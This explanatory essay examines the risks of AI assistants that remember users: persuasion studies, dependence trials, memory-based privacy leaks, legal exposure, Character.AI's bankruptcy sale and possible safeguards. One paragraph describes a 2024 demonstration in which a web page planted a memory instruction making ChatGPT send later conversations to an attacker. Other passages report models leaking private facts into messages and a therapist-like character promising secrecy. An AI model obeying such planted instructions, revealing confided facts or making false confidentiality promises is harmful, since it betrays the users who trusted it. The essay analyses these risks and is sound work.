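Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, had 900 people debate online for ten minutes on questions such as whether students should wear uniforms. Each participant argued for an assigned side against either another person or GPT-4. Some opponents received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. The researchers then measured how far the participant's own opinion had moved towards the opponent's side.

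With the six facts, GPT-4 raised the odds of greater agreement by 81 percent compared with human opponents without them, with a margin of error from 26 to 161 percent. Without the facts, GPT-4 raised the odds by 22 percent, which could have been chance. Human opponents who received the facts did no better than those who didn't.

The 81 percent figure compares a machine that had personal facts with humans who had none, so it mixes two differences. The effect of the facts alone comes from comparing GPT-4 with and without them:

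$$\frac{1.812}{1.219} \approx 1.49$$

That is a 49 percent rise in the odds, which the original article called statistically significant. But Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Author Correction*, have since reported a calculation error. The margin of error runs from a 3 percent fall to a 128 percent rise, so the experiment does not establish that the facts made GPT-4 more persuasive.

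A much larger study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025, later published in *Science*), found a small effect. In it, 76,977 UK adults talked to one of 19 models about a political issue. Giving the model information about the participant, such as their initial opinion and their reasons for it, added 0.43 points to the average change of opinion on a 100-point scale, with a margin of error from 0.22 to 0.64. The researchers tried three ways of using personal information, and none added more than one point, while other changes had larger effects.

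| Change | Added persuasion, in points |
|---|---|
| Giving the model information about the person | 0.4 |
| Using ten times as much computing power to train the model | 1.6 |
| Telling the model to rely on facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Having a second model pick the most persuasive reply (open-source models) | 2.3 |
| Holding a conversation instead of showing a written message (GPT-4o) | 2.9 |
| Using a newer version of GPT-4o | 3.5 |

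The two studies' results conflict less since the correction. Salvi and colleagues' margin of error is wide enough to include an effect as small as the one Hackenburg and colleagues found. The designs also differ. Participants in Salvi and colleagues' debates defended a side they had not chosen, which may have left their real opinions easier to move. Hackenburg and colleagues' models could learn about people during conversations of up to ten turns, so advance information may have added little. Tailoring also adds less when a model's general argument is already strong.

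Other results are just as mixed. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) cites studies in which messages tailored to people's personality or values beat generic ones, and large studies in which tailoring added little. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), personalised appeals raised more money for charity than generic ones in one experiment but not in another. In both experiments, appeals tailored to a different sort of person than the recipient did worse than generic ones. An assistant with an out-of-date memory could therefore be less persuasive than one with no memory.

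None of these experiments used anything like four winters of conversations about someone's job, father and regrets. Six demographic facts would not reveal that the woman feels guilty about her mother, and researchers could hardly ask a model to exploit such guilt. Luettgau and colleagues studied something closer to her situation and found that personal details made people slightly more likely to follow advice, but their assistant was trying to help. The evidence so far suggests that most of a model's persuasive power does not depend on knowing the person. Hackenburg and colleagues found that models persuaded people mainly by packing their replies with factual claims, and that the methods that made the models more persuasive also made those claims less accurate. An assistant with no memory of the woman could mislead her in that way about pensions or care homes.

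### Who has a reason to use what she said

A company has more reason to steer its users if it earns money from what they buy. Meta announced in October 2025 that it would use people's conversations with its Meta AI assistant to select the advertisements and posts they see on Facebook and Instagram. It excluded conversations about topics such as health, religion and politics. OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in the United States in February 2026. It matched them to the current conversation and, if users allowed personalisation, to past chats. OpenAI said that advertisers would not see the chats and that advertisements would not affect ChatGPT's answers. Anthropic said the same month that Claude would remain free of advertising.

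A stairlift advertisement beside an answer about the woman's father is not manipulation if a clear label shows her that somebody paid for it. It would be harder to detect that a model had learned to recommend paid care slightly more often because users who received that advice bought more. A rule against using health conversations may also exclude less than it seems to, since her questions about unpaid leave and stairlifts reveal a good deal about her father's health without naming an illness.

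### Trials of dependence

Two large trials separated the effect of memory from the effect of talking to an assistant regularly. In the shorter one, *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), researchers at Google DeepMind had 992 people talk to a model about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. The model had either no information from outside the current conversation, a summary of the earlier conversations, or a profile based on a questionnaire.

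People felt closer to the model each day, but memory did not increase this closeness. In a test about unusual uses for a household object, people accepted no more of the model's impossible suggestions when it remembered them, but they accepted slightly more of its plausible ones. With memory, the number of personal details they revealed also grew faster over the week. These two differences come from exploratory comparisons, so they need to be replicated. Participants did not report disclosing more to the model with memory, which suggests that someone might tell such an assistant more without noticing.

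After the five days, participants were more comfortable asking a chatbot for advice than asking a friend, an acquaintance or an expert. Comfort with asking people fell in both the group whose assistant remembered them and the group whose assistant did not, but not in the questionnaire group. Memory therefore can't explain the drop. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a model using a large bank of survey answers seems more like a machine, and so less like a substitute for a friend. Every participant talked to an AI, so a week of thinking about difficult relationships may also have contributed to the drop.

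In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) assigned 2,028 UK adults to talk to versions of a model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They adjusted the model's internal activity directly to make it warmer and more inclined to build a relationship, or colder and more formal. Some versions could also see the user's earlier chats.

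On 100-point scales, people who used the warmer versions felt about 6 points sadder when conversations ended and were about 6 points more interested in future AI companionship. They found these versions more appealing at first, but most of the difference faded within the month. Among all participants, 23 percent came to want the AI more while liking it less, which Kirk and colleagues treat as a sign of dependence. For every 23 people who talked to a warm version instead of a cold one, about one more person showed this pattern. Warmth had no detectable benefit for participants' emotional or social health.

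Memory moved people's view of the AI about 3 points from "tool" towards "friend", while warmth moved it about 14. Memory had no detectable effect on well-being or on how much people liked the AI. One reason may be that warmth feels like being remembered, since people rated the warmer versions as more personalised even when those versions had no access to earlier chats.

Studies link heavier chatbot use to worse well-being but can't establish the cause. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, followed 981 people who used ChatGPT daily for four weeks. Those who spent longer with it ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable, even after adjustment for their starting levels. But participants chose how long to talk, and someone having a bad month may talk for longer. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed users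 of Character.AI, a service that lets people create and talk to AI characters, for about a year and found that companionship use predicted lower well-being. Only 439 of the 1,182 participants completed the second survey.

If the woman wants to avoid dependence, a plain, rather formal assistant that remembers her may be safer than an affectionate one that doesn't. But the trials lasted at most four weeks, so they cannot show what happens over several years.

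### Information that belongs to a setting

The woman's doctor, her brother and two friends know that she was depressed two years ago, but that information can still be private. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's 2004 account of privacy, *contextual integrity*, explains this better than the common view of privacy as secrecy. *Can LLMs keep a secret?*, by Mireshghallah, Kim and colleagues, summarises the account as saying that privacy depends on whether information flows appropriately, which means according to the norms of the setting. Those norms concern who sends the information, who receives it, what it is about and on what terms it is shared. A patient tells her doctor about depression so that the doctor can treat her. The doctor follows the norms if he or she tells a specialist for the same purpose, but breaks them by telling the patient's employer.

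An assistant with one memory for everything can easily break such norms. Suppose the woman asks in October whether her old depression might explain why she is so tired, and the assistant stores the fact. In January she asks it to write to her manager requesting six months of unpaid leave. The draft explains that her father has had a fall and adds that, given her history of depression, time away would also protect her own health. That sentence is true, might help her case, and would be appropriate in a letter to a counsellor. But she mentioned her depression to get advice about tiredness, and her manager decides on promotions.

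She can delete it if she reads the draft carefully, but she couldn't if she had let the assistant send routine messages for her.

### How often remembered facts leak

Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues (2025), in *CIMemories*, tested for this kind of mistake. They invented ten people, with an average of 147 stored facts each about matters such as health, money and relationships. A model then wrote messages for each person in about 45 situations, such as applying for a bank loan. GPT-5 judged which facts were necessary for a message and which were inappropriate, answering as people with strict, moderate and relaxed attitudes to privacy. The researchers counted only the facts on which all three agreed.

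Each model wrote every message five times. The *violations* score is the share of facts that a model revealed at least once where they did not belong, and the *completeness* score is the average share of necessary facts that it included.

| Model | Violations | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15% | 44% |
| GPT-5 | 25% | 57% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 59% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46% | 53% |
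| Qwen-3 32B | 69% | 58% |

A violation rate of 25 percent does not mean that one message in four contained a leak, or that each fact had a one in four chance of appearing in any given message. It counts a fact as leaked if it slipped out even once across all the messages. If a fact has probability *p* of appearing in each message where it doesn't belong, the chance that it appears in at least one of *n* such messages is

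$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If each message has a 1 percent chance of a violation, the chance of at least one violation reaches 33 percent after forty messages. When GPT-5 wrote each message once, its violations rose similarly, from 0.1 percent after one task to 9.6 percent after forty. The cumulative figure is the relevant one for someone who uses an assistant for years, because she can't take back a fact once her manager has read it.

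The models often identified the relevant area of life but misjudged which details to share. When GPT-5 wrote to a financial aid office, it included 82 percent of the necessary financial facts but revealed 14 percent of the unnecessary ones. Telling models to protect privacy did not solve the problem, because they tended to share either everything or nothing. Leaks also became more common as the store of memories grew.

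The test used imaginary people, relied on a model to judge what was appropriate, and covered models that newer ones have since replaced. However, *PiSAs* (2026) still found leaks from GPT-5.6 Sol, released that year, in systems that serve several users, even with a strong privacy instruction. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) describes how further training to make a model more helpful can make it worse at judging what to share, so that it might mention an inheritance dispute in a visa application.

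Remembered facts can also turn up where they don't belong in answers to the user herself. Pulipaka and colleagues tested models with memories from one part of a user's life that were irrelevant to a question about another part. The median failure rate was 53 percent, again on cases chosen to make models fail. These failures reveal nothing to outsiders, but they may make the answer worse. If the woman asked how pensions work and the assistant took her depression into account, it might give her a simplified answer she didn't need.

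### Who else can reach the store

A friend's memories are hard for anyone else to get at, but an assistant's memory is text on a company's computers, which a court can order the company to keep or hand over. In May 2025, a US court hearing a copyright case brought by *The New York Times* ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations, including ones users had deleted. The order stayed in force until September. If the woman and her brother went to court over their father's estate, her brother's lawyer might ask for the chat in which she said she half hoped her father would refuse her help.

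Another danger is that an intruder who gets into her account can quickly read everything she typed over four years. An attacker may not need her password. In 2024 the security researcher Johann Rehberger showed that a malicious web page could plant an instruction in ChatGPT's memory that made it send later conversations to an attacker. OpenAI blocked that method, but an assistant that reads websites and emails for its user will always read some text written by strangers.

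Another company may also acquire what an advisor has stored about its users. *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) reports that Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026, and asked the court for permission to sell or license nearly everything it owned. Users had treated its characters as friends, therapists and romantic partners. Jones (2026), in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*, reports that when two consumer groups tested a character posing as a therapist, it told them that "anything you share here stays just between you and me."

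State attorneys general set nine conditions for any sale of user data. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*, found that Character.AI's draft contract included none of them. In mid-November the company chose an opening bidder, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, which had existed for one day and offered $10 million for the app and its user data. Hong (2026), in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*, reports that the deal put no privacy limits on the buyer. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*, reports that Character.AI tried to keep the bidder's backer secret until the judge required it to name the investment firm Octave Advisors.

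*Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say* (Constantin, 2026) reports that forty-two attorneys general asked the court to block the sale. They said the data covered more than 21 million American accounts, including 2.1 million belonging to minors, and that the company had promised users it would never sell their data.

Smirks and Pangs won the auction in early December with a bid of more than $32 million. That price also covers the brand, the apps and the AI models, yet it comes to less than $2 per American account. According to Character.AI's announcement, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), user data will move with the platform, except for the accounts and data of under-18s. The company denies that this is a sale to a data buyer, because the new owner intends to keep the service running and users will keep their characters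 and chat histories. It describes the buyer as committed to high privacy standards but names no specific limit on the use of adults' chats. The sale still needs the court's approval, and the hearing is on December 7 and 8.

The attorneys general seem to have won some protection for children, since the final terms exclude minors' accounts, but a teenager who gave a false age may still count as an adult. For adults, the transfer preserves informational continuity very well, but it also gives a new company things they confided before it existed.

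### What doctors and lawyers owe, and what AI companies owe

When the woman's father's doctor retires, her father's file also passes to someone he didn't choose, but the new doctor has the same duty of confidentiality as the old one. US privacy rules let a medical practice pass its records to a buyer that will have to follow the same rules. Lawyers have a duty of confidentiality too, and a legal privilege usually prevents a court from forcing them to reveal what a client said when seeking legal advice. Doctors and lawyers must also avoid or manage conflicts of interest, and those who break the rules can lose their licence.

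These duties have exceptions, such as when a patient threatens to kill someone. But they follow from the professional's role, while much of what an AI company owes its users depends on its own terms of service, which it can change. General laws on data protection and consumer fraud also apply and are stricter in Europe than in most of the United States. What a user tells an assistant is not automatically privileged. In February 2026, federal judge Jed Rakoff of New York ruled that a fraud defendant's exchanges with Claude about his own case were not privileged, partly because Claude is not a lawyer.

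Jack Balkin, a law professor at Yale, has argued that companies holding large amounts of personal data should become *information fiduciaries*. A fiduciary, such as a trustee, must act in another person's interest. Much like a doctor's patients, users depend on these companies, can't see what they do with the data and have little choice but to trust them. Balkin would therefore require the companies to keep data confidential, take reasonable care of it and not use it against the people it came from.

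Lina Khan and David Pozen, also law professors, criticised the proposal in 2019. They pointed out that a company's directors already owe duties to its shareholders, and asked how those directors could also be loyal to users if the company makes its money by selling users' attention to advertisers. A doctor who earned most of her income that way would have a conflict of interest even if she promised to be loyal to her patients. They also feared that a vague duty would make such businesses look respectable and distract lawmakers from stronger measures, such as limiting targeted advertising or breaking up dominant companies. Balkin replied that the law can put the duty to users first, as it already forbids companies to increase profits by breaking other laws.

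Khan and Pozen were writing mainly about social media, and their objection has less force against an assistant funded by subscriptions. The comparison with doctors also fits an assistant better, because people ask it what they should do. A duty of loyalty would clearly forbid the hidden commission on carers' loans. It would do less to keep a sentence about depression from being included in a letter by mistake, since preventing that is a matter of care and engineering. If the duty is to still apply after a bankruptcy, the law has to bind the buyer too, because a company's own promise may not.

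### Which safeguards would help

The simplest safeguard is a memory that users can edit. If the woman deletes the line about her depression, the assistant can't repeat it, provided the company also erases it from old chats and other copies. But she would have to predict which facts might embarrass her later. She may also want the assistant to remember her depression, because it matters when she asks whether she could cope with three years of full-time care.

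Separating memories by topic is meant to solve that problem. Hannoon, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory*, tried a mild version on seven models. They gave each model the same memories as before, but sorted under headings such as health, employment and finance, and let the sorting software add new headings as needed. Leaks from one topic to another fell by an average of 8.8 percentage points, from about 56 percent, and the models made slightly better use of helpful memories. Agreement with the user's stored beliefs hardly changed. Strict selection of memories again did too much harm. It cut leaks to 24 percent but raised failures to use helpful memories from 23 to 71 percent.

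Hannoon and colleagues found that headings work best when each memory clearly belongs under one of them. The woman's question about leaving her job involves her work, health, money and family. A strict barrier between topics would suit the letter to her manager but not the advice that came before it. Sorting by recipient would make more sense, because the assistant could then use everything when talking to her and only selected facts when writing to someone else.

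Keeping the memory on her own phone or computer would protect it from the company's creditors and from a thief who broke into the company's systems. A court could still order her to produce it. The protection is also incomplete if the model runs on the company's computers, because her device then has to send the relevant memories with each question. A model small enough to run entirely on a phone avoids this but will usually give weaker advice. Neither arrangement would stop the assistant from putting the wrong fact in a letter.

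Automatic expiry limits every kind of exposure, because nobody can leak, buy or demand a record that no longer exists. But she would lose more from it than from any other safeguard. If the assistant deleted everything after a year, it would lose the pattern of the past four winters, which is the most useful part of its record. Keeping different facts for different periods would work better. The assistant could delete the details of her depression after a few months and keep the dates on which she talked about resigning.

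Until companies offer such choices, she can make some of them herself. She could ask about her tiredness in a temporary chat that the assistant won't remember, and discuss her job in ordinary ones. When the assistant drafts the letter to her manager, she should check each sentence for anything she wouldn't tell him herself.
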